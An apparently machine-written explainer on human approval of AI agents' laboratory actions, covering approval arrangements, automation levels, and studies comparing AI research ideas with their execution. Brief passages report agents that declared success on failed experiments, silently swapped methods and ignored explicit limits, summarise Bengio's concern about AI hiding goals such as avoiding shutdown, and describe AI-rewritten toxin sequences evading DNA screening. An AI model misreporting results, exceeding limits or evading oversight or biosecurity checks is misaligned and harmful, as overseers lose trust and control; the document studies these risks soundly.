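# Human approval of AI agents' real-world actions: when an agent may act alone, and why its ideas and its actions are trusted differently

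## What does it mean for a person to approve an AI agent's action?

Human approval of an AI agent's action, often called human-in-the-loop approval, means that a specified action does not happen until a person agrees to it. An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by calling software tools. Some tools only look up information, while others operate equipment such as a pipetting robot, a furnace or a microscope stage. Laboratories are a good place to study approval because agents there use both kinds of tool, and a mistake in operating equipment can use up a sample or damage an instrument.

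Computers controlled laboratory equipment long before language models existed. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) credits Jan Żytkow and colleagues with the first AI system to control such equipment directly, in 1990. King's robot Adam later chose and ran experiments on yeast genes to decide between competing hypotheses, and its successor Eve screened compounds for new drugs. King traces the modern self-driving laboratory to Eve. In these laboratories, software chooses experiments, automated equipment runs them, and the results inform the next choice.

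The robot scientists Adam and Eve each did one kind of job. Yanguas-Gil (2026) points out in *Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* that a language-model agent needs no task-specific training or programming. It can also produce different outputs from identical inputs. An engineer can learn which commands a fixed program may send by reading it, but nobody can do that with an agent, so a person has to approve a particular request, a plan, or a set of limits instead.

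### From a model's text to a moving machine

A language model produces text, and the program around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The harness sends the model the user's goal and a description of the available tools. The model replies with a structured request to use a tool, and the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the next prompt. This repeats until the model treats the task as finished or the harness reaches a maximum number of rounds.

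A tool call is one such request. The Model Context Protocol, a shared standard for connecting models to tools, defines the format of these calls. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) uses a weather service as an example. The request contains the tool's name and one argument, the city, and the reply contains the temperature and conditions as text. An "inject sample" request has the same structure, with a well and a volume in place of the city. If a value is out of range, the tool can return an error message, and the model can correct the value and try again.

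Yanguas-Gil describes the rest of the route for a reactor that grows thin films by atomic layer deposition. The model writes its request in JSON, a plain-text data format. The harness translates it into a call to a Python interface that permits a small set of operations. That interface passes the command to LabVIEW, the laboratory software that operates the reactor.

*Lightfall* (Pandolfi, Guenzing and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar chain at a synchrotron, a facility where scientists study materials with intense X-ray beams. The agent's call goes to a software layer that presents every motor, detector and shutter in the same form, and from there to the facility's control system. A device driver at the bottom of any such chain converts "move to 12 millimetres" into signals for a particular motor controller, which then turns the motor.

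A person could step in at any point in this chain, but the most useful is just after the tool call, when the request is complete and readable and nothing has moved yet. How readable it is depends on the interface. The film reactor's agent can request only a few named operations, so a chemist would see a name and some numbers. Yanguas-Gil contrasts the reactor with an atomic force microscope whose agent writes Python scripts that run directly on the instrument. To approve one of those scripts, a person would have to read code.

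A correctly formed request can still be a bad one. According to *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026), models reliably produce valid tool calls with physically unreasonable values, such as a microscope stage tilt of 95 degrees or a negative exposure time. Software can catch a negative exposure time more easily than one that is possible but wrong for the sample.

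### One turn of the laboratory cycle

Chemists describe the work of a self-driving laboratory as a design-make-test-analyse cycle, in which the analysis of each experiment feeds the design of the next. The A-Lab in Berkeley, which searches for new materials, runs this cycle overnight with nobody in the room. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* describes its robots mixing powders, baking them in ovens and scanning the product with X-rays.

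At the design step, the next sample is only a recipe that specifies the powders, their proportions and the temperature. The software could ask a person to approve the recipe at this point, and changing it would waste nothing. The robots use up the ingredients when they mix and bake them, so the last time to ask without risking waste is just before mixing starts.

Testing mostly gathers information, but it occupies an instrument and sometimes consumes the sample, so a laboratory might want a person to approve tests that need a lot of instrument time or use up scarce samples. The analysis step has no machine action to approve, so a person would instead judge whether the agent has interpreted the X-ray pattern correctly. This check is easy to skip, but a wrong interpretation sends the next round of experiments in the wrong direction.

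The remaining step is the handover from analysis back to design. *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as the step that currently needs a person in every iteration. Robots have made and tested samples for years, but deciding what to do after a surprising result has been much harder to automate. Laboratories now want to give that job to language-model agents.

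### Four arrangements

A laboratory that wants a person involved can arrange it in four main ways.

| Arrangement | What the person sees | When | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | One request, with its values | Before that action | The action does not happen |
| Approval of a plan or campaign | The list of steps, or the limits on them | Once, before work starts | The work does not start |
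| Supervision with a power to stop | Live status, readings, camera images | While the work runs | The work continues |
| Review afterwards | The log and the results | After the work | The actions stand |

In *From Prompts to Protocols*, Angelopoulos, Cahoon and Alterovitz (2026) give a clear example of a person approving an agent's actions one at a time. At the University of North Carolina, they connected an agent with more than 40 tools to laboratory orchestration software, which schedules tasks across instruments and collects the data. Tools that only read information run immediately, but those that alter equipment, samples or records wait until the user explicitly approves.

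This division spares the user from approving every sensor reading, but it works only if somebody has classified the tools correctly. The shared standard provides labels for read-only and destructive tools, though Model Context Protocol (2026) stresses in a post that every label is only a hint. As a precaution, a tool with no labels is treated as one that may change or destroy things. The standard also does not require anyone to ask for approval. According to the Model Context Protocol specification, there "SHOULD" always be a person able to deny a tool call, and in technical standards "SHOULD" means a recommendation. Developers decide how to ask the user and, in practice, whether to ask at all.

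A single approval can also cover many actions. When an outside program requests access to Pandolfi and colleagues' synchrotron software, the user sees a prompt to approve or deny the request, and the software rejects it automatically if the user doesn't answer within a short time. An approval lasts for the whole session and covers everything the program does during it.

Approving a plan differs from approving a campaign, even though both happen once and in advance, because the person can read every step of a plan. The North Carolina system draws the plan as a diagram of linked tasks that the scientist can edit. In 35 attempts at one colour-mixing plan for a simulated laboratory, the agent got 33 right, and in one of the two failures it mixed the colours without first fetching a beaker. Somebody looking at the whole diagram has a fair chance of noticing this error, but somebody approving one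 dispensing step after another might well miss it, since each step looks fine.

A campaign is a series of experiments with one objective and one set of limits. The agent chooses the steps as results come in, so the person cannot review them in advance. Instead, the person approves the campaign limits, which are the objective, methods, samples and budget within which the agent may act without asking again. Laboratories can combine campaign approval with other arrangements, as Liu and colleagues did in Toronto by adding an emergency stop and a history log.

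When a person supervises an agent instead of approving each action, the agent carries on unless the person intervenes. The synchrotron software shows pause, stop and abort buttons on the same screen as the detector readings and the agent's reasoning, and a scan continues unless somebody presses one. Supervision therefore depends on someone or something noticing trouble. At the A-Lab, a jammed rack or spilled sample halts the work and sends an e-mail and a message to a graduate student, who may be asleep but can log in from bed and look through the cameras. If the student doesn't wake up, the laboratory loses time on any fault the robots cannot clear themselves. A fault that no sensor registers is worse, because the ovens stay on and the only safeguard is a person who happens to be watching. Even that person may press stop too late, because a robot can dispense a reagent faster than anyone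 can read about it.

Reviewing an action afterwards cannot prevent it, but it can correct what people conclude and what they permit next time. This requires a good record. *Agentic AI for Self-Driving Laboratories in Soft Matter* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the system log what information the agent used, which tools it called, which constraints the software checked and what experiment finally ran. The A-Lab is an example of late review. A 2023 paper in *Nature* reported that the laboratory had autonomously made dozens of new materials within days. Long after the robots had finished, outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims, and a correction followed.

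### Levels and functions of automation

Engineers worked on what an operator's silence means decades before anyone connected a language model to a robot. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied remotely controlled vehicles and mechanical arms for underwater work. Computers could not yet run such an arm alone, and human operators struggled with murky water and delayed signals. The solution was to have the computer do short stretches of work under a person's supervision. In one system from the same laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, the operator could record the motions for unscrewing a nut. The computer then turned the nut, pulled, measured the force to check whether the nut was still on the bolt, and repeated this until the nut came free. The operator could press a stop button or take the controls at any point.

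Sheridan and Verplank described ten levels of dividing work between a person and a computer. At the lowest level, the person makes all the decisions. At slightly higher levels, the computer lists options or recommends one. At level five, the computer selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level six, it selects an action and informs the person in time to stop it. At level seven, it does the whole job and reports afterwards. At level ten, it decides both whether to act and whether to inform anyone.

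Levels five and six could look almost identical on a screen, with a description of an action and a couple of buttons. If the person doesn't respond, however, the level-five machine keeps waiting and the level-six machine goes ahead. Designers of agent software choose between these behaviours when they decide what happens after a prompt times out, and users may not know which one the designers chose.

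A single scale is limited because it treats a job as one thing. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the job into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

The settings vary widely across real laboratories. A conventional pipetting robot is highly automated in carrying out actions but chooses none of them, because a person wrote its program. What King calls an agentic scientific system searches the literature, analyses data and proposes what to do, but need not act on the physical world. The North Carolina agent gathers and analyses data without asking anyone and drafts whole experimental plans, but a person must approve before anything changes. King reserves the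 term "self-driving laboratory" for systems that choose, run and interpret experiments in a closed loop.

A laboratory has no single level of autonomy, because proposing actions and carrying them out are different functions that can be set separately. It can let an agent propose freely while tightly controlling what the agent does. Parasuraman and colleagues also warn that automation changes people's work and can add new demands, so approving actions may not be easy. A chemist who used to inject samples and now approves injections has a different job and can make different mistakes.

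### Three questions about one request

Suppose an agent measures a plate of 96 small samples, finds that the last column reads low, and asks to rerun the plate. The person at the screen sees one request and two buttons, but the request raises three largely unrelated questions.

One question is whether the rerun is a good idea. This is a matter of idea quality, which means how good a proposed hypothesis or experiment proves to be when properly tested. If a clogged pipette tip left that column short of reagent, measuring the same wells again will give another low result, and the agent should have asked to prepare new samples. If the plate reader made an error, a rerun will reveal it with little effort. If the compounds in the column are weak, the rerun will take an hour only to confirm that. An agent that reruns only disappointing plates will also bias the data over time.

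Another is whether the agent can do what it proposes (its execution competence). It has to fetch the right plate, load it the right way round, notice if some wells have dried out since the morning, and recover if the gripper slips. Even a brilliant diagnosis of the low column isn't evidence that it can do these things.

An agent also needs authority to act, which means having permission, however competent it is. The plate may belong to another research group, somebody may have booked the plate reader for the afternoon, or the wells may hold the last of a patient's sample, which the head of the laboratory wants to keep. In such cases, the agent may lack permission even if its idea is sound and its robot is steady. Permission does not guarantee competence either, since an agent with full permission to rerun plates all week may waste every one of them.

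The approve button allows only one answer to all three questions. A chemist who finds the diagnosis convincing may click yes without considering the gripper or the booking sheet, and the log will record the rerun as authorised.

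## Why separate what an agent proposes from what it does?

The usual reason for giving an agent more freedom to propose than to act is that a bad action can do more harm than a bad proposal. If a chemist rejects a bad proposal, the laboratory loses a little computing time and the few minutes spent reading it, whereas a bad action may injure someone or destroy something irreplaceable.

This argument would hold even for an agent that was equally unreliable at having ideas and at running experiments. Whether agents are better at the first than the second is a separate question, which researchers have tested by scoring ideas before and after people carried them out. Outside the laboratory, *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) makes a similar distinction between taking an agent's advice and handing it a whole task, because an agent with a whole task may also act on the user's behalf.

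### What a mistake costs

Protein design offers a measurable example of the difference. Many medicines work by attaching to a target protein, and engineers used to spend months designing a small protein that would do this. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how the company's language model, Claude, can speed up the computer work, although testing the designs in a laboratory still takes weeks.

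In one campaign against scorpion toxins, Claude generated 318,484 designs in 64 hours, according to EconoTimes' *Citrini Says Lab Costs Nearly Triple Computing in Claude Protein Test* (2026). Only 211 went on to laboratory tests, 180 picked by Claude and 31 added by researchers. Citrini Research, an investment research firm, put the cost of testing at almost three times the cost of computing. On average, then, one test cost more than 4,000 times as much as one design.

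Seventeen of the 211 candidates met Anthropic's standard for binding, so about 92 percent failed. That is tolerable in a design campaign, because the failures cost only money and the 17 successes are what the campaign was meant to find. A lab would quickly stop using a pipetting robot that missed nine wells in ten.

Cheap designs can still add up to an expensive campaign. Horsman (2026) notes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that a larger Anthropic project with 15 targets used 12,500 hours of computing on H100 AI chips. He guesses that laboratory tests added more than $100,000.

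The price of a test can also change. The technology news site GeekWire visited AI BioDesign, a research initiative in Seattle, where one experiment ran 6 million DNA sequences through a sequencer at once. The sequencer reads everything in a single tube and shows which designs worked. This could greatly shrink the gap between designing and testing, but only for molecules whose performance shows up in DNA, and not for furnace recipes, which can't be tested together in one tube.

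Looking only at money also leaves out the chance to catch a bad idea in stages. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how Gary Peltz of Stanford looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two candidates himself, and Co-Scientist, an agent that generates and ranks hypotheses, chose three. In tests on live human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs showed any benefit, while two of the agent's blocked the scarring. The wrong guesses hurt nobody because they were tested on cells before any could reach a patient.

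Each of these filters takes somebody's time, though. Vivek Natarajan, who helps lead the Co-Scientist project, warns that one invented claim on page 10 can invalidate a whole output, and it may take a specialist to spot it. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 600 scientists, who reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. A poor idea that survives the reading stage takes bench time from a better one, even when the experiment is safe.

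### What scientists say they would hand over

Two sets of interviews from 2026 suggest that scientists don't simply welcome AI's ideas and treat its actions warily, as the cost argument would imply.

*Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, from the Seattle research institute Ai2, reports interviews with 17 scientists in the natural, applied and social sciences. Ai2 found them through a network it had built during earlier surveys. The interviewers asked the scientists where they would welcome an agent, what could go wrong and what safeguards they would want.

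Many participants wanted help carrying out tasks, mostly on a computer, involving large datasets, code, documentation and administration. Several checked AI answers against the original publications, and some worried about tools that retrieve only the studies supporting a favoured hypothesis. Ai2 grouped the concerns into validation, privacy, objectivity, accountability and transparency. Only validation is mainly about whether the answer is right. An agent that opens confidential files to produce an analysis has failed on privacy even if the analysis is correct, and a researcher who cannot find out how the agent reached its answer may be unable to defend the answer.

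The participants disagreed about ideas. According to EconoTimes' *Ai2 study finds scientists want checks on AI research agents* (2026), one biologist refused to use AI to generate research ideas, while an anthropologist was open to automating routine descriptions of methods and results. The biologist's refusal makes more sense as a wish to keep the part of science they value most than as a worry about bad ideas, which are easy to discard. Some participants also feared that they or their students would stop learning, which can happen even when every AI answer is correct.

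Ai2 describes the work as exploratory, not a survey of scientific opinion. It included only seventeen people, all from an existing network, so it cannot show how common any view is. They were talking partly about tools they used and partly about agents they expected to see. Ai2 also builds AI tools for scientists, so it has a stake in the subject.

In *Beyond the Desk*, Hou, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the University of California San Diego focused on physical work. They interviewed 12 people, including neuroscientists who implant sensors in rodents' brains, fusion researchers who make delicate fuel capsules and a scientist who studies primates in the field. Where possible, the interviewers visited participants' workplaces and had them demonstrate their work. Each participant then sketched an ideal AI assistant.

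Participants gave three reasons for keeping AI away from hands-on work. A mistake could ruin months of effort or put people in danger. AI is awkward to use in clean rooms and at remote field sites. And much of the skill is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't write it down. A fusion researcher, for example, can tell whether something is wrong from the feel of a capsule in a precision tool.

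The assistants that participants imagined would mostly monitor tasks, organise the laboratory's knowledge, keep an eye on scientists' health and scout field sites. But participants also wanted help with hands-on chores, so they weren't against machines doing physical work. They seem to have ruled out work where a mistake would be expensive. This is close to the argument from cost, but it doesn't treat all ideas one way and all actions another.

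Hou and colleagues recruited scientists, mostly in the United States, by e-mail, word of mouth and referrals from other participants. They let each person decide what "AI" meant, and most talked about chatbots such as ChatGPT. The interviews are therefore good evidence about what these scientists value, but weaker evidence about how they would treat an agent that already runs a robot well.

In a third study, *From Overload to Insights* (2026), people worked with an agent that helps scientists analyse complex data. They were willing to rely on it when it cited sources, explained what it was doing and left room to intervene, and they wanted human oversight of sensitive actions.

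What scientists do may differ from what they tell an interviewer. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. All three researchers have ties to OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The scientists had signed up for a plan for academic researchers, so they were probably keener on AI than most. They often asked the AI what to investigate when they were exploring research directions, but once they were developing a particular question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it.

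### The opposite division of labour

In an interview with the biotechnology magazine GEN, Stanford professor Le Cong proposed that people frame the objectives, set the constraints, govern the risks and interpret the results, while AI handles the execution, which is the job the San Diego participants most wanted to protect. He thinks a fully self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He compares his proposal to a self-driving car, whose passenger chooses the destination but doesn't need to drive.

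Cong argues for machine execution on the grounds that people are inconsistent. He cites a 2016 *Nature* survey of 1,500 scientists, in which about 70 percent had failed to replicate other people's experiments and half had failed to replicate their own. Somebody skips a step, the temperature is slightly different, or the protein comes from another batch. A machine can repeat such details exactly. It can also take over work that people find tedious. Builders of robotic laboratories gave this as their goal in an NPR report, *Scientists in 'autonomous laboratories' are starting to outsource work to robots* (Riddle, 2026).

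Cong worries that if AI interprets everything, "it will start to generate fake stuff", as models already do when they invent citations. A plausible but false conclusion is harder to notice than a spilled sample, and it may go into a paper and shape the next year's experiments. The dispute over the A-Lab's materials fits this worry, since it was about what the results meant.

The two sides have different fears. People who keep AI away from lab work fear a ruined animal surgery, a broken capsule or losing a craft they enjoy. One San Diego participant didn't want AI to take away the chance to "do the actual work". Cong fears that nobody will notice when the reasoning goes wrong. In *Does science need autonomous AI?*, Hosseini (2026) dislikes both arrangements. He argues that people who merely check an autonomous system become an add-on to their own science, and he would prefer AI that checks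 people's work.

Cong is talking about routine execution, so the disagreement about execution is narrower than it looks. He would have the agent follow a protocol someone has already written and ask a person before doing anything outside it. On those terms, a scientist could hand over a familiar dilution series and still do the brain surgery by hand.

Cong's car comparison is less convincing. GEN reports that self-driving cars crash 68 percent less often than human drivers in the same environment, and credits the figure to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. That rate can be measured because cars drive an enormous number of similar miles and people count the crashes. A robot running a new protocol has no such record. Cong also considers it fairly unlikely that an AI could cause physical harm such as releasing a virus, because it would need a human accomplice to manufacture one. But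 a laboratory that automates its routine work has fewer people at the bench who might refuse to help. Cong co-founded LabOS and MedOS, so he has a stake in how laboratories adopt AI.

### When a proposal is already an action

The cost argument holds only if someone examines the proposal. Suppose an agent suggests 40 experiments overnight, a tired postdoc clicks "accept all" in the morning without reading them, and the robots start work. The agent had no authority to act, but in practice it chose which experiments ran, and the approval only delayed them.

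It can be hard to tell afterwards that this happened. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, almost all of them include a step where a person approves something, such as a hypothesis before laboratory work begins. If the system records only "accepted" or "rejected", the log doesn't show whether someone studied a proposal for an hour or nobody read it.

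In the ChatGPT messages, scientists asked for clarification, checking or revision after about a third of requests, on average. They may well have checked many of the other answers elsewhere, in a paper or with a colleague, but we can't tell from the messages alone. They followed up more often when a request needed more expertise.

A careful reader can also approve something dangerous because it looks ordinary. Rinsing a vessel with acetone between runs is routine, but if the previous run left concentrated nitric acid in the vessel, the mixture can react violently. Rejecting the step would be easy, but a chemist who sees only the line "rinse with acetone" has no reason to do so, because the hazard comes from what the vessel held before.

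The problem is more troubling in biology, where a proposal can itself be the hazard. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) used AI to rewrite the sequences of known toxins while trying to preserve their structures. Companies that make DNA to order use software to screen for dangerous sequences, and some of that software missed many of the rewritten versions until its developers updated it. The researchers worked entirely on computers and made no toxins. But anyone who obtains such a sequence can try to order the DNA from a less careful supplier, and deleting the sequence from the agent's output doesn't help once somebody has copied it.

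So "ideas first" is safest when a reviewer can recognise a bad idea and revealing it does no harm. For the scorpion-toxin binders, a laboratory test made bad ideas recognisable. But someone reading a long protocol on a screen can judge it only by their own knowledge and whatever context the agent included.

### A system that only explains

Some researchers would go further and build AI that takes no real-world actions. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals of its own. They worry that training AI to imitate people, please them or complete tasks could give it unintended goals, such as avoiding shutdown, and that a capable system might hide those goals.

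In this design, a world model generates theories that could explain the data and tracks how probable each one is. An inference system then uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. For the plate whose last column reads low, it might assign a 60 percent probability to a clogged pipette tip, 30 percent to a plate reader fault and 10 percent to weak compounds. The system would have no goal that a rerun would serve, so it would have no incentive to skew the probabilities to get a rerun approved.

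Bengio and colleagues would also use Scientist AI to control other systems. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm, and software would block the action if that probability was above a threshold. This would address the acetone problem if Scientist AI knew what was in the vessel. People would still have to decide what counts as harm and where to set the threshold.

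One objection to Scientist AI is that a few lines of code could turn a question-answering system into an agent. A user could ask which command is most likely to give a pure sample, send the answer to the robot, feed back the result and ask again. A harness runs the same loop around a language model. The goal would be in the loop instead of the model, which might remove the danger of the model scheming for its own ends, but the robot would still carry out the commands. Keeping Scientist AI from acting therefore depends partly on who is allowed to connect it to which systems.

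An older objection is that the person reading an AI's answers may not be able to judge them. In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, suggested in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which plans a route and leaves the driving to a person. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, answered in *Reply to Holden on "Tool AI"* (2012) that people may be unable to foresee the consequences of a complicated plan even when a machine displays it to them. Most drivers can recognise a silly route, but a 200-step synthesis is harder to judge. Bengio's probability estimates partly answer the objection, since the reader could use them to decide where to look, but the reader would then have to trust the estimates.

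### Will tools stay tools?

In Karnofsky's car, the machine plans and the person drives, which is the reverse of Cong's. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that this arrangement would not last. He argued that competitors who let the machine act would be faster and cheaper, because they would not have to wait for a person to read its advice and act on it. He also argued that acting makes a system more intelligent, because a system that can choose what to look up, which calculation to run and which data to learn from will give better answers than one that only receives what people supply.

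The second prediction has held up well. Co-Scientist produces hypotheses by directing a group of subagents that generate, criticise and rank them. Even a laboratory that only wants advice will probably get it from an agent. But the actions involved are searches and calculations, which don't affect samples or equipment. A laboratory can accept Branwen's point about intelligence and still require approval before the agent moves a robot, as the North Carolina system does.

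The economic pressure to let agents act is harder to dismiss, and it grows when generating ideas costs less than testing them. Testing then becomes the bottleneck, and the natural response is to automate it. Google DeepMind gives this as the reason that it and other companies are investing in automated laboratories. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* describes a language model connected to a laboratory run with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The model proposed experiments, learned from the results and cut the cost of producing a protein by 40 percent. A company with results like that has little reason to go back to a model that only gives advice.

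In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the technology researcher Eric Drexler replied to this kind of argument. He argued that people can get most of the value of advanced AI from many separate services, each with a limited task, and have no compelling need for a single agent with broad goals. A laboratory could use one service to propose experiments, another to check them and a third to run the approved ones. This would meet the demand for automation without giving one system control of the whole process, though people would still be tempted to connect the services and stop checking what passes between them.

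The temptation to skip human review depends on how much waiting for it delays the work. A robot that could run a new reaction every ten minutes through the night would miss dozens of experiments if it had to wait until morning for approval. But when a cell line takes three weeks to grow, waiting an hour for a biologist to read the plan makes almost no difference.

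## Are agents better at ideas than at carrying them out?

If agents are better at proposing ideas than at carrying them out, that would be one reason to let them propose freely while checking their actions. The best evidence comes from computer science, where experiments run as programs and researchers can score an idea separately from the work of testing it. In 2025 agents did seem better at proposing, because experts admired AI-written ideas while agents mostly failed to run experiments. By late 2026 agents could do most of the engineering in machine learning research, and they were now weakest at deciding what a result means and what to try next.

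### AI ideas before and after testing

In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited 104 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. Forty-nine of them wrote one research idea each, taking five and a half hours on average, and 79 reviewed ideas (some did both). An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced ideas on the same seven topics, such as reducing bias or factual errors in language models. It wrote 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and then ranked them to find the best.

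The reviewers didn't know which ideas came from the agent. Every idea followed the same template, and a language model rewrote them all in one style to remove clues. The AI ideas averaged 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the human ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The AI ideas scored slightly lower on feasibility, but that gap could be due to chance.

The comparison may have favored the agent. Most of the human writers came up with their idea on the spot, and on average they ranked it only in the top 43 percent of their own past ideas. The reviewers also often disagreed. When Si and colleagues split them into two groups and compared which ideas each group ranked best and worst, the groups agreed 56 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

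Because an idea can impress a reader and still fail, the same team then had people test the ideas. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025), 43 experts carried out 24 AI ideas and 19 human ones. Each expert named some preferred topics and received a random idea from one of them, without learning whether a person or an agent had written it. The experts had three months, spent an average of 103 hours each, and submitted their code and a four-page paper. They could change details such as the dataset but not the proposed method. Then 58 reviewers, who also didn't know where the ideas came from, scored the finished projects.

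| Average score out of 10 | AI ideas before testing | AI ideas after | Human ideas before testing | Human ideas after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures, and the differences were statistically significant (p-values between 0.001 and 0.025). By the end the human ideas scored higher on every measure, but with only 43 projects that lead could be chance. Counting each of the 181 reviews separately makes the lead significant on excitement, effectiveness and overall quality, but several reviews of one project aren't independent evidence. The safest conclusion is that the AI ideas lost their lead, without necessarily ending up worse.

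Some of the drop may be regression to the mean. Before testing, reviewers had given these 24 AI ideas an average of 6.00 for expected effectiveness, while AI ideas in the earlier study averaged about 5.5. A batch with unusually high scores would probably score lower the next time, even if nothing were wrong with the ideas. That might explain half a point of the almost two-point drop in effectiveness.

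People implemented all the projects, so these results don't show that AI is better at thinking up experiments than at running them. Reviewers judged the two sets of projects almost equally faithful to the original ideas and gave their code the same average score, so worse implementation doesn't explain the fall. The study measured the quality of the ideas, and those that seemed better as proposals did not turn out better when carried out.

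Si and colleagues looked for the cause in the reviewers' comments. Reviewers who read only a proposal often assumed that the method would work. Reviewers who saw results noticed that a method barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had never been compared with a strong alternative. In most cases, an idea's score before testing only weakly predicted its score afterwards. A scientist who approves an agent's plan after reading a description of it is in much the same position as the reviewers who read only a proposal.

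All the ideas were about prompting language models, and the model that wrote the AI ideas dates from 2024, so the fall might be different in size, or absent, with newer models or in other sciences. *Beyond Autonomy*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats the fall as a problem that might be fixable. It describes a system that automatically implements ideas on a large scale and uses the results to search for better ones. The talk also introduces CollabSkill, a method for separating a person's contribution to joint work from an agent's. CollabSkill ranks agents differently from tests in which they work alone, so the agent with the best solo score may not be the best one to work with a chemist.

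### Agents that run their own experiments

Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025) argued in *AI Scientists Fail Without Strong Implementation Capability* that weak implementation was the main thing holding back AI scientists. Their most striking figure was Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 1.8 percent on PaperBench, a test in which agents reproduce machine learning papers from scratch. But that score covers only one type of requirement, whether the code ran successfully. The best overall score in their table was 26 percent, from an OpenAI model.

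*EXP-Bench* (2025) found a similar weakness in agents on 461 tasks drawn from AI papers. Agents scored 20 to 35 percent on separate parts of an experiment, such as its design or its code, but only 0.5 percent of their attempts produced a complete experiment that ran. Failures compound across steps, so an agent that succeeds at each of four independent steps 30 percent of the time will complete all four less than 1 percent of the time.

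PaperBench scores have since risen modestly. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports 29 percent for OpenAI's Codex agent running GPT-5.5 and 34 percent for the paper's own system, AiScientist. It cites 41 percent for machine learning PhDs who had 48 hours. The grading model has changed since 2025, so comparisons with that year's scores are rough. Much of AiScientist's advantage came from storing plans, code and failed attempts in files that later agents can read. Without those files, its score fell by about six points.

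UniPat AI's *PAPERBENCHX* (October 2026) extends the same kind of test beyond machine learning. Agents have to reproduce 93 published results in fields including chemistry, materials science and photonics, using each field's specialist simulation software. The evaluators delete the output of the agent's program, rerun the program from scratch and score only the new output. A full reproduction has to earn more than 90 percent of the marks. The best of ten agent set-ups fully reproduced 13 of the 93 results, and 71 were not fully reproduced by any of the ten.

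Average marks ranged from 28 to 59 percent, so agents often completed a good part of the task. They were better at building the model and running the simulation than at showing that the output supported the paper's claim. A simulation of the wrong physical system can still run without an error, so this kind of failure is hard to spot from the log.

Original research, unlike reproducing a paper, has no known answer, and agents have more ways to go wrong. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, had a chain of agents attempt four machine learning projects, from the idea to the finished paper. Three failed during implementation or evaluation, and the fourth passed review at an experimental conference for AI-written work. In one of the failures, the coding agent treated a slow training run as an error and switched to a simpler method, so anyone who had approved the original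 plan would have received a different experiment. The agents also declared success when an experiment had plainly failed.

Newer agents are much better at the engineering. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and a separate computing budget. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. Most of the collaborators the researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix.

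The researchers who wrote the unpublished papers then reviewed the agents' work and rejected both submissions, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents had started from sensible hypotheses, close to the researchers' own first approaches. But the agents dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small, weak tests, and one that had set aside 42 hours for exploration settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers pointed out serious flaws, the agents added caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all of the same mistakes in another run.

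Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Still, bias can hardly explain an experiment that the agent never ran. The agents also ignored explicit rules on how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be, which is a separate worry from bad research. A paper that runs onto a tenth page hurts nobody, but an agent that ignores a page limit might also ignore a limit on reagent volume.

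### Holding execution constant

In most of these tests the agent both chose the experiments and ran them, so a low score can come from a poor choice of experiment or from a bug in the code. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) separates the two by giving each job to a different agent. The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second agent, the Coder, writes the program, runs it and reports the result. The Researcher then decides what to do next.

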